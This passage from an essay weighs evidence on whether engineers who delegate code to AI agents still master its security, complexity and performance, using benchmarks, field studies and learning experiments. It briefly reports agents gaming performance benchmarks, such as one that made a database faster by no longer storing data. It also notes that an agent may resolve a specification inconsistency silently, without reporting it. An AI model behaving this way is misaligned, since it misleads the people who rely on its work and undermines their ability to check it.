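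Reading the code might not have revealed the fault, because certain rules were missing and there was no wrong line to spot, as there would be with a wrong calculation. A person would have had to know this type of database to look for those rules, and could otherwise have read every line and found nothing odd. Nagli, one of the Wiz researchers, told Fortune (2026) that it was a very simple exposure that they had also found in many other vibe-coded applications.

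### How secure human code is

This evidence counts against delegation only if people write more secure code by hand. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that security benchmarks typically have no matching human-written code for comparison. SusVibes has a rough baseline, because human programmers originally wrote every one of its features with a security flaw. They therefore score 0%, compared with 37% for Fable 5.1.

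That comparison is unfair to the humans, since the researchers picked only features that people had got wrong. But the programmers who wrote those features were working on real projects and presumably understood their code in the sense of premise 4, and they still left it open to attack.

The experiments offer a fairer baseline, which is low. In the study by Jost and colleagues, 96% of the working programs written without AI didn't guard against requests forged by another website, 79% could let an attacker's text run as code in a visitor's browser, and 40% stored passwords insecurely, even though all participants had been asked to think about security. With Gemini, insecure password storage fell to about 19%, while the other two figures hardly changed. Password storage has a standard solution that appears thousands of times in a model's training data. The task called for that solution by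 asking for user accounts, but gave no indication that programs should guard against forged requests.

Programmers did not write all their own code before language models, either. Perry and colleagues cite earlier research that found that 15.4% of Android apps contained snippets copied from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and that nearly 98% of those had vulnerabilities.

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (August 2025), a large comparison, found that AI-generated code was simpler and more repetitive but had serious vulnerabilities more often than human-written code. Models have changed a lot since then. Among the thirteen models tested for *Beyond Passing Tests*, the more capable ones produced code with far fewer security problems per thousand lines. Current models may have caught up with the average programmer, but we would need a new comparison on matched tasks to know.

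### Models that look for flaws

Models also find flaws that people missed. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed nearly 500 security bugs in one month with the help of AI agents. Much of Firefox predates coding agents, and skilled people have searched it for flaws for years. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, write that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found previously unknown vulnerabilities in decades-old code.

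An agent can even work out a missing access rule if the surrounding code contains enough clues. One SusVibes task came from Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. Its programmers had once published the error log, which could contain sensitive data, at an address that anyone on the network could open. According to Compagna, Fable 5.1 first read the project's login code and the code that serves files. It wrote that "static paths bypass the view auth check", meaning that files served from such paths skip the login, and it put the log behind the login. No other agent on Endor Labs' board solved this task. Fable could solve it because Home Assistant already required a login for similar pages, and the agent only had to apply that rule to the log.

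Models are still unreliable at finding vulnerabilities in application code. On Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, which tests this skill, GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score, 35.58. The score combines the share of the flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are right, so a low score can mean missed flaws, false alarms or both.

A second model would catch some of what the first one missed. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the best single model produced working and secure code for 113 of the 450 tasks, while at least one of the six models did so for 198. All six failed on the other 252. A model might still recognise a flaw in finished code that it would have introduced itself, so these failures don't measure how many flaws a team of reviewing models would miss, but they do suggest that models share many blind spots.

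The alternative is for people to read everything, and that is expensive. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions on SusVibes, of which 67 were secure, and nothing on the surface distinguishes the two kinds. Haynes assumes that an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs half an hour for each:

156 × 0.5 hours × $100 = $7,800

The agent's full run cost $672. This ratio gets worse as agents get cheaper, because people don't read any faster. Haynes also assumes that half an hour is enough to find the flaw, although human programmers originally let every one of these flaws into their projects.

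### Delegating the review as well

Many programmers will therefore have one model write the code and another check its security. Suppose the hospital engineer does this with the invoice page. The second model will quite likely flag that the page doesn't check who is requesting an invoice, since this is among the best-known mistakes in web programming. The first model can then add a check, but somebody has to tell it who may see which invoices. A parent may need to see a child's invoice, but perhaps only until the child turns sixteen. Clerks in the billing office need to see most invoices, while laboratory clerks don't need to see any. The models can raise these cases and propose the usual rules, but only the hospital can specify its policy.

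A programmer can keep her mastery of this part of security without reading the code. She has to decide who may see what, write that rule down, and then try to break it herself, for example by logging in as one customer and requesting another's invoice. A formal proof could cover every such request, but it too requires somebody to state the rule first. This work is closer to specifying than to programming. The founder of Moltbook said that he had supplied "a vision for the technical architecture" and AI had done the rest. If that vision had included who may read the database, he could have had an agent test that rule before he opened the site.

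Other flaws, such as the wrong order in Vyper or the password check that returns too quickly, depend on technical detail that no policy would mention. A programmer who delegates both jobs does give something up here, because if neither model reports a flaw, she can't tell whether the code is sound or both missed it. But the human baselines suggest that relatively few programmers could have told by reading the code. Most already relied on security specialists, libraries and frameworks that prevent common mistakes by default. When Ong and Vikati had two agents build the same web application and attacked the results with 33 tests, they concluded that the scores mostly reflected the framework and not the agent. Wiz likewise suggests that agents that set up this type of database should switch on its access rules by default. The people who choose such defaults protect thousands of programmers who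 have never thought about the problem.

Premise 5 is right about an engineer who delegates the writing and asks nobody about security, though code she wrote by hand would often have been unsafe too. If she also delegates the review, she may end up with safer code than she could have written. But she will know less about why it is safe and, given Perry's results, she may think it is safer than it is.

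Security differs from the other two constraints because the engineer also has opponents. Resilient Cyber mentions an unsophisticated attacker who used Claude to breach 14 companies. Vercel argues that defenders have the same tools and the clear advantage of knowing their own code. An engineer who has never read her code has given up part of that advantage. She keeps the rest as long as the code is private, because her agents can read all of it while an attacker's agents have to work from outside.

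## Whether programmers still master complexity and performance

The hospital's billing software can become a little slower and harder to change with each release, even though nobody intends it and all its tests pass. According to premise 5, an engineer who doesn't understand the program can't prevent this.

Complexity matters because it makes code hard to change. If three of the nine files each calculate the remainder of a bill differently, a programmer who wants to handle late corrections has to change all three. If she finds only two, the software will give two different answers for the same bill. The surest way to measure complexity is therefore to have somebody make a change and see how long it takes and what breaks. Because this takes a lot of work, researchers usually count features of the code that tend to accompany complexity.

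| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Repeated blocks of code, often of ten statements or more | Code that does the same job in different words, like the three calculations |
| Branching | The separate paths through a function, or how deeply its conditions are nested | Links between functions, and whether the billing rules really need so many branches |
| Static-analysis warnings | Patterns that a checking tool flags as likely mistakes or bad habits | Bad design that fits no known pattern (and some warnings are false alarms) |

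The total numbers of branches and warnings also usually rise as a project's code grows, even if the code is no more tangled than before.

### One change, made by hand

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, work on a Java website for finding recipes. In the first phase, about half of the participants added a feature, some with an AI assistant and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to 75 new developers, who had to extend the feature without AI.

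The developers who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The finished code was also about equally good. It averaged 8.49 and 8.44 on CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that drops for each of some 25 known bad patterns. (CodeScene, the company that sells this score, employs Borg.)

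This is good evidence against a disaster, but not against a moderate problem. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Many participants also took breaks, so the researchers often had to rely on people's own estimates of how long they had worked.

The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025, and most participants with AI used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. The typical participant with AI added 123 lines, compared with 166 for the typical participant without it. But one participant had the AI do as much as it could and added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a large styling library. Coding agents make it much easier to add that many lines.

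### Months of changes in real projects

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied whole projects over months. They matched 806 open-source projects that had added a settings file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. They used each project's own history and what other projects did in the same months to estimate how it would have developed without Cursor, then compared this estimate with what actually happened.

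Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used the same method on projects that began to accept whole changes from agents such as Codex and Claude Code, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. They separated projects that already used an AI editor from those with no earlier trace of one. An asterisk marks results that could be due to chance.

| Change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
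|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted | 806 | 401 | 117 |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity (branching and nesting) | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Duplication | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |

With Cursor, the gain in speed was gone after two months, but the added complexity remained. In the third group, complexity rose without a lasting gain in speed.

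Most of the extra complexity seems to have come with the extra code. Using a second model that tracked each project's size and pace from month to month, He and colleagues found that Cursor raised complexity by only about 9% and had no clear effect on warnings. A larger program is still harder to change, but a team may accept that if it gets more features.

Both studies also depend on the matched projects being comparable to the projects that adopted agents. Agarwal and colleagues found some differences in complexity and warnings even before adoption, which suggests that the match was imperfect.

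These results don't really contradict the recipe experiment. If AI makes code 9% more complex, a single change might take a few minutes longer. An experiment with 75 people working at very different speeds would not detect that delay, but it could still add up over hundreds of changes. The recipe experiment also timed people making a change, while the other study counted branches and warnings, and code can score worse on these without being noticeably harder to work with.

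He and colleagues found that projects added less code after their complexity had gone up. But they estimate that complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel out the speed gained from Cursor, so an increase of 42% can't explain why that gain vanished so quickly. They suspect that many developers got frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tracked how code decayed as models kept extending it. In the study, 15 models built 36 programs from scratch and then extended them repeatedly, without being told what would come next. One program, a search tool for source code, has to handle only Python at first, then two more languages, and eventually another three. An agent that builds Python into every part of the program in the first step will have a lot to rewrite later.

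The researchers measured how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. They gave each function a "mass":

mass = number of paths × √(lines of code)

"Erosion" is the share of a program's total mass in functions with more than 10 paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. Ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 per function, or 200 in total. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 50%.

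Erosion averaged 68% in agents' programs, compared with 34% in 473 open-source Python projects. It rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human projects. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240. It wrote nearly the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, when one small helper function could have handled them all.

Part of the gap comes from the standard prompt, which only told the agent to solve the problem. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 49% to 21%, well below the human average. However, the share of steps at which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. For most models, the code started out better but still got worse with each step. *Beyond Passing Tests* mentions that the wordiness may arise because training on human preferences tends to reward longer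 answers, but nobody has tested this directly for code.

Standing instructions may help in real projects too. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked again at the projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent. Complexity rose by 53% in those that had no files of standing instructions for AI tools and by 27% in those that had some. Teams that write such files are probably more careful in other ways, so the files may account for only part of the difference. In a separate sample of company projects, teams never edited about three quarters of these files after writing them.

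### Whether the next agent has a harder time

An agent will often make the next change too, so the hospital might care less about how the code looks than about whether an agent can still work with it. Two experiments in 2026 tested this by giving agents the same task, starting from code written either by agents or by people.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared how well agents built on code written by agents and by humans, using only code that had passed its tests. Agents tended to do worse when they started from an agent's version, by up to 13.1 percentage points. In the 454 cases where the choice of version decided the outcome, the human version was the better starting point 64% of the time. Most of the usual measures of complexity did not explain this difference. The clearest signs of trouble were small differences in how the code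 checked input and handled errors.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, ran nearly 2,000 such comparisons with newer models. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own earlier changes than when they started from the developers' changes. But in two thirds of the cases, the agent's earlier code failed tests of the work it was written for, and the disadvantage disappeared in the cases where that code passed them all.

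The two teams disagree about whether code that passes its tests still hinders the next agent. The newer models may explain some of the disagreement, as may the small size of Pan's tasks, in which the developers' own change was typically 17 lines long. But both teams found that the problems came mainly from what the code did, and much less from how tangled it was. At the hospital, code that treats every notice as a new payment would hinder work on the next feature however neatly the agent had written it. Pan and colleagues sensibly advise agents to make sure that all earlier tests still pass, but the agents in their experiment never saw the tests they were failing.

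Clean code seems to help coding agents only slightly. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, gave Claude Code pairs of projects that behaved identically, one clean and one messy. It succeeded equally often on both, but used 7% to 8% fewer tokens, the units of text that users pay for, on the clean ones. Their employer sells tools for keeping code clean, so it would probably have preferred a larger effect.

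None of these three experiments had a person take over from the agent. If the agent gets stuck, the engineer has to work on the 240-line function herself, and we don't know how much longer it takes her to change code written by a current agent than code written by a colleague.

### A page that lists a thousand orders

Performance is easier to measure than complexity, but a program that gives the right answers may still have a hidden performance problem. Suppose an online shop asks an agent for a page that lists its orders with each customer's name. The agent's code displays every name correctly, but it fetches the list of orders from the database and then makes a separate query for each order's customer.

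With 1,000 orders, the page sends one query for the list and 1,000 for the customers, which makes 1,001. If each takes 2 milliseconds, somebody who opens the page waits about 2 seconds:

1,001 × 2 ms = 2,002 ms

| Orders | Queries | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0.012 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 2 seconds |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 20 seconds |

A single query can join the two tables and return every order with its customer's name. It takes somewhat longer than 2 milliseconds because it returns more data, but it saves a thousand trips to the database.

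A test with five orders won't expose the problem, because both versions show the same page and nobody notices 12 milliseconds. A programmer who reads the code may well spot it, since a query inside a loop is one of the best-known mistakes in database programming. But writing the code by hand doesn't reliably prevent the mistake. It became well known because programmers made it themselves, often with a library that hides the query behind an expression like "order.customer".

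There is little good evidence on how fast models' code is when nobody asks for speed. *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of a related question, how much energy the code uses, and finds that the evidence is limited and that results vary by model and task. In one of these studies, 20 models solved 878 programming puzzles, and even their correct solutions could use more energy than people's, though puzzles are a poor guide to how code will perform on a shop's database.

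### Agents against expert programmers

When people do ask for speed, researchers can compare the agent's work with an expert's. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) draws 102 tasks from the histories of ten well-known projects, each based on a change that made the software much faster. The agent gets the old code and a slow script, and has to speed up the code without changing the results.

To succeed, the agent must reach at least 95% of the expert's speedup. *PerfAgent* (2026) reports that the experts' median speedup was 2.43. At that rate, the expert's code cuts a 10-second job to 4.1 seconds, and the agent's code may take at most 4.3 seconds.

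The way to average speedups matters as well. Suppose an agent makes one test 1,000 times faster and another 10 times slower. The geometric mean, a common choice for ratios, calls this a tenfold improvement:

√(1,000 × 0.1) = 10

But if each test took one second before, the two together now take just over 10 seconds instead of 2, so the program is five times slower. Shetty and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives 0.2 and reflects this slowdown.

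In May 2025 the best model, Claude 4, matched the experts on fewer than 5% of the tasks, although about 70% of its programs were correct. Current models are far better at most kinds of programming, so that score is mainly a historical baseline. The agents often looked for the problem in the wrong place or avoided the fast low-level languages that many of the experts had used. A smaller model, o4-mini, also had trouble implementing a solution it was given. Even with a description of the expert's solution, it succeeded on only 5.7% of tasks at the first attempt.

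Newer benchmarks are more demanding. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) has 498 tasks from nine widely used projects, again with an expert's solution for each. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), published in November, gives agents 32 programs, many of them scientific, and the agents must work out for themselves which parts are worth speeding up.

An agent may also reach a target in a way nobody wanted, like the one that sped up a database by no longer storing the data. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui and Ma, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent software on 12 long tasks. No combination was best on every task, and some of the largest speedups came from shortcuts that worked only on the benchmark. Somebody therefore has to check, on data the agent hasn't seen, that the faster program still does its job.

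### Who knows that a target is needed

Defenders of delegation can reply that speed is ideal to delegate. An agent can run a program, time it, change it and time it again all night, which few people have the patience to do. It needs only a target, so the shop could ask for a page that opens within half a second with 10,000 orders. The agent could then fill a test database with made-up orders, find that the page takes 20 seconds, and look for the reason. A current agent would very likely find the joined query, because it is a standard remedy.

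I think this reply is largely right about known performance problems, but the benchmarks can't show that it is right about problems nobody has noticed. In GSO and SWE-fficiency, the agent receives a slow workload to improve, so somebody has already noticed that speed matters. The shop's agent was asked only for a list.

Noticing this mostly takes knowledge of how people use the system. The shop's manager knows how many orders there are and how long her staff will wait for a page. The hospital's billing office knows that 10,000 bills arrive in a busy hour, and can use that figure to check whether the software is fast enough without reading the nine files. If the software handles the bills one after another, it has 3,600 ÷ 10,000 = 0.36 seconds for each. At 2 seconds per bill, it would need more than five and a half hours to process one hour's bills.

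A programmer still has to know to ask whether a program will stay fast as its data grows. Somebody who has never programmed may assume that a page will open as quickly with 10,000 orders as it does with five. An experienced engineer knows, even without understanding the particular program, that software often slows down as data accumulates, so she will test it with more orders. A company can also turn this lesson into a rule, such as an automatic check that rejects any page that sends more than 20 queries.

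Knowledge of the implementation matters more when making a program faster can introduce errors. An agent might speed up the hospital's billing page by keeping a copy of each payment instead of looking it up every time. If the first insurer then corrected its payment from $700 to $750, the page could still show $700. An engineer who knew about the copy would ask how the program updates it. One who didn't know could still catch the error with a test that sends a correction and reloads the page, if she thought to test corrections.

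Slowness is hard to overlook for long because staff complain when a page takes 20 seconds to load, whereas a stranger can read an invoice without anyone noticing. Monitoring tools can also record which pages are slow before anyone complains, and an agent can work through the list. So premise 5 is mostly wrong about performance, as long as somebody measures the program under realistic conditions.

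The argument is stronger for complexity, which has no equally good number to aim for. An agent told to keep every function below 10 paths can split a tangled function into twelve pieces that are just as hard to follow. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents' contributions with people's on four measures of structure, and no agent did best on all four.

The engineer can contribute knowledge of what is likely to change. The agents in SlopCodeBench had to guess whether more languages would be added. The hospital engineer may know that a third insurer will join next year and that insurers revise their rules every January, so she can tell the agent to keep each insurer's rules in one place. To do this, she needs to know the hospital and have a rough idea of how programs fit together, but she doesn't need to know every line of the code.

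To find out whether the agent has done so, she could read the code, have another agent inspect it, or track how much changes cost. In the runs that Orlanski and colleagues recorded, the average cost of a step more than doubled between the first step and the last. A team that never reads its code would still see such a rise on its bill, but only after the code had become tangled.

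## Whether engineers become business analysts

A business analyst at the hospital would begin by asking the billing clerks how they bill a patient with two insurers and what tends to go wrong. She would also follow some real bills from treatment to final payment. Clerks may disagree about the rules, or leave out exceptions they know too well to mention. The analyst gets someone with authority to settle the disagreements, writes down the rules, and later checks whether the finished software follows them.

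She would probably have heard about corrected payments by the end of the first morning. The engineer apparently never raised the subject with the billing office, so the double claims were a failure of analysis at least as much as of programming. Contrary to the argument, delegating the code does not seem to have turned the engineer into a business analyst, and the second insurer might have been better off if it had.

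### Four jobs that became one

Large organisations once divided software work among several kinds of employee. Ian Cooper, in *These are the days of miracle and wonder*, takes four roles from *Structured Design*, a 1970s textbook by Yourdon and Constantine. The last two columns apply them to the hospital:

| Role | What the person decides | In the billing feature | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
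| Analyst | What the customer needs | What the second insurer owes, including after a correction | The engineer, in part |
| Designer | How to divide the system and meet requirements such as speed | Which part of the system receives payment notices | The agent |
| Programmer | Which algorithms and data structures to use | Whether a second notice replaces the first or adds to it | The agent |
| Coder | How to write this in a particular language | The lines of Python | The agent |

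The split between programmer and coder dates from when people punched code onto cards. The programmer wrote a detailed coding specification, and the coder translated it. Once compilers did most of the translation, one person could easily do both jobs, and people began to use "programming" and "coding" interchangeably.

Cooper thinks agents have taken over only the coder's job and some of the research programmers used to do. He describes having an agent design a tool to catch configuration mistakes in Brighter, an open-source library he works on. The agent's first design missed that users configure Brighter at several levels. A later one contained two ways of checking rules, although the project already had a pattern for this. He caught both problems in conversation, while the design was still a document, and thinks the software would have been harder to maintain if he had accepted the agent's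 proposals.

So the argument's conclusion is roughly true of the hospital engineer, who asked for a result and left the design to the agent. It is false of Cooper, who didn't write the code either but did the design himself.

Even coders did more than translate. Cooper quotes Herbert Benington, who wrote about the production of early large programs, as saying that coding should be mechanical but in practice "uncovers inconsistencies" in the specification. A human coder could take an inconsistency back to the programmer, but an agent may resolve it without reporting it. An engineer who wants to give up only the coder's job therefore has to make sure the agent reports the inconsistencies it finds.

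### When departments built their own software

People have expected to do without programmers before. Fourth-generation languages let users state what they wanted instead of spelling out each step, and Cooper recalls that in the mid-1990s they seemed as if they might dominate software development. With products such as Microsoft Access, a business department could build its own application from forms and a database.

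This worked well at first, because departments no longer had to wait for the IT department. But the tools took training and experience to use, and an accountant or logistics expert who learned them had in effect become a software developer. When she left, her colleagues often couldn't maintain what she had built. The tools also worked poorly for anything their makers had not foreseen. IT departments rewrote many of these applications in ordinary languages, and Cooper believes this cost more overall than having IT write them in the first place. Some organisations banned the practice. A few fourth-generation languages, such as SQL for querying databases, did very well in narrower uses.

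In that episode, business experts became programmers, whereas the argument predicts that engineers will become business analysts. The comparison with agents is loose, though. An agent isn't limited to cases its makers foresaw, and a department can ask it to maintain the software as well as write it. In an earlier essay, Cooper expected language models to disappoint as a way of writing software, for the same reasons fourth-generation languages did. He now thinks it would be foolish to deny that agents will write most code. But he still holds that software costs more to own than to write, and a weekend project can't show whether agents have changed that.

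### Whether it is a demotion

People who conclude that engineers become business analysts mean it as a demotion. But by their premise 1, an engineer who still writes precise specifications has kept the core of her job.

A critic could answer that analysts traditionally wrote rough specifications, which programmers then made precise by turning them into programs. If so, the engineer has moved from exact specification to approximate specification, which is a real loss. She can avoid it only by deliberately finding another way to be exact.

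The difference between the two roles may also be one of responsibility. Unlike a business analyst, an engineer is responsible for the program's security and speed. Delegating the code to a model doesn't by itself change this. If strangers can read a hospital's invoices on a web page, the hospital will still call the engineer, even if a model wrote the page.

"Becoming an analyst" can mean that engineers spend their time differently, that their coding background matters less, or that they lose the skill to go back to writing the code themselves. The strength of the evidence varies widely among the three.

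### How engineers spend their time

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cites a study that followed professional developers over time, in which 82% said they spent less time writing code. Their work had shifted toward checking code. This is probably true of most engineers who use agents, given how much code models now write.

Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked what has become possible instead. In August 2026 they invited 4,000 developers at Microsoft to name anything they could now do at work because of AI that they couldn't do before, and they analysed 331 answers:

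| What AI made possible | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar work, faster | 45.0% | Two fairly large changes in a day, when even a simple feature used to take one or two days |
| Work that was out of reach | 36.9% | A back-end developer who now covers the whole system |
| New kinds of work around AI | 12.4% | Directing agents and deciding when they have finished |

The remaining answers named no specific task. Some developers described a job much like the predicted one. One barely opens an editor except to compare versions. Another reported that AI writes more than 90% of the team's code and that the people act as "a protective layer". A third expected engineering to consist mostly of refining the criteria for when work is done, which is close to specification.

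Only a small minority gave such answers, but their share is a poor measure of how common the job is. The researchers asked about new abilities, not how people spend their days, so someone who directs agents all day may have mentioned something else. Fewer than one in eleven of the people invited replied, and the respondents worked at a company that builds and sells these tools.

The larger group who took on work that had been out of reach doesn't fit the conclusion well, because many of them now do more kinds of engineering than before. A back-end developer who starts building web pages has moved away from the analyst's job, at least if she learns something about web pages. Choudhuri and colleagues caution that people gain reach first in this way, and that understanding has to come later.

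Laycock (2026), the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes another division of work in *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*. She keeps meeting executives who have built an application over the weekend and want to know why their engineers aren't ten times faster. By "citizens" she means people who aren't engineers. At the hospital, a billing clerk would request the feature and an agent would build it. The engineer would then decide whether it protects patients' data, whether it would pass an audit, and whether anyone will understand it in two years.

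In this picture the clerk does the analyst's work, and the engineer keeps the parts of the job that analysts never did. Laycock adds that her slogan is about where value is moving, not really about roles. She argues from experience rather than data, and her company sells engineering expertise. But her questions do come up when a business starts to depend on a program, and a clerk who knows billing thoroughly may not know to ask them.

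Engineers clearly spend their time differently now, but "analyst" describes only part of their work. Much of the rest is reviewing, testing and supervising.

### Whether a coding background still matters

The best evidence that a software background matters less comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, in which people outside software occupations reached a verified success nearly as often as people in them. The study did not follow the programs after the session ended. An accountant who built an invoicing program in Microsoft Access in 1995 would have counted as a success by the same standard, because the program did what she wanted on the day she finished it, even though problems began when she left the company.

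The result still shows that people who know their field can now often get a working program without a programmer. That may be all they need for a small tool that one person uses for a month, but the result doesn't show that they can keep a larger program working.

A coding background seems to remain useful mostly for checking AI's work. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil and found that their decisions to use AI depended mostly on whether they could check the result, and less on deadlines or the difficulty of the task. One engineer said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do," because otherwise she couldn't tell whether the answer was right.

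Domain knowledge serves the same purpose. One of the Microsoft developers called it a bulwark against the AI's fabrications and worried about missing more of them as it went out of date. At the hospital, someone who knew billing would have caught the double claim, and someone who knew web programming would have caught the invoice page that anyone could open. An engineer needs both kinds of knowledge to catch both kinds of mistake.

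### What happens to skills that people stop using

Checking code takes skill, and people may lose skills they don't practise. Choudhuri and colleagues use the term "hollow orchestrator" for a developer who still approves the work but can no longer understand it.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which Haldar cites, is the classic account of how this happens. It describes factories and power plants where automatic controls had replaced manual ones. The designers automated whatever they could and left people the rest, which usually meant watching the controls and taking over when something went wrong.

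An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few small adjustments, and it moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing above and below the target. Operators keep this skill only by using it, so a person who has watched an automatic plant for years may have become a beginner again. Operators also learn how the plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they find this knowledge hard to recall if they seldom need it. Yet when an operator has to take over, something unusual has probably happened, and the work requires more skill than usual.

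Watching is also harder than it sounds. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. It is unclear, too, how a person can tell which of the computer's decisions to reject if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than people. Bainbridge mentions one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process back to manual.

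Suppose an agent makes all the routine changes to the billing software for two years. Then, a week before the insurers' new rules take effect, it gets stuck on a 240-line function that it has tangled too badly to fix. The engineer now has to make the hardest change of the two years, having made none of the routine ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's reasoning to agents in general and adds that some of their users may never acquire the basic skills.

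Losing skills is less dangerous in software than in a chemical plant. A plant operator may have seconds to respond, whereas an engineer can often switch a feature off, restore last week's version or try a different agent. A programmer who has forgotten how to build a tree data structure can look it up. But these remedies help least with finding out what is wrong, which is the slow part of the job.

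Evidence that experienced people lose skills comes mostly from other occupations. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites a study of doctors who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found such growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but a drop of a fifth is worrying. Yao also cites a study in which call-centre workers seem to have learned from an AI assistant, because when it broke down they still handled chats faster than they had before they first used it.

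Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. An engineer could similarly fix one bug a week without the agent. She wrote that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training because they give people the least practice, even though such training sounds wasteful when everything works.

### Learning a new library with an assistant

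Researchers know more about whether people acquire new skills with AI than about whether they keep old ones. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 people learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All of them used Python every week, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and retrieving a set of records, some of which were missing.

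Half of the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed. The assistant could see their code and write a correct solution to either task on request. All participants then took a quiz without AI. It covered the ideas behind Trio, reading code that uses it, and finding errors in that code. Participants knew in advance about the quiz, but the researchers had also told them to work as fast as they could.

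People with the assistant scored 50% on average and people without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The paper also reports a 17% loss, but gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It was largest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people without the assistant had made more errors and had to fix them.

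The participants who used the assistant gave up this knowledge and got very little in return. They finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although all of them finished the second task in time and four of the 26 people without the assistant did not. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing messages to the assistant.

Although Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, more than half had been coding for seven years or longer. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

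The averages conceal a large difference between people who had the same assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using it:

| What people did with the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
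| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix their errors over and over | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the upper three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the people who had no AI. The 12 in the lower three rows averaged 33%. Those who wrote some code themselves but left the debugging to the assistant had the lowest score and were also the slowest.

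Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with. That can't explain all of the results, because the assistant was assigned at random and the group that had it still learned less overall. But the table doesn't show that asking more questions would have raised a particular person's result from 39% to 86%.

A quiz taken minutes later is also weak evidence of what people know after a year. The participants used a chat window. Shen and Tamkin did not test agents, but they expect the loss to be larger with them, since writing a question makes a person think about the task and an agent needs fewer questions.

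### Students who learned more with a model

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchains, carbon capture or gene editing) and write a short essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT or a similar tool. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%.

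Some of that gain is doubtful because more students in the AI group broke the rules during the test. Leaving out those who admitted it cut the gain by almost half. A second test a week later didn't have this problem, and the AI group still scored 3.9 points higher, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

Two further trials with students had differing results. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proofs in which students received access to an AI system either early or late. Those with early access got slightly better homework marks but did no better on an exam without AI. *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a trial at the University of New South Wales in which 55 computing students solved three beginners' tasks in C. Those with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks and those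 with a search engine 69%, but two days later the search-engine group scored higher.

| Trial | Subject | Unaided test | With AI | Without AI |
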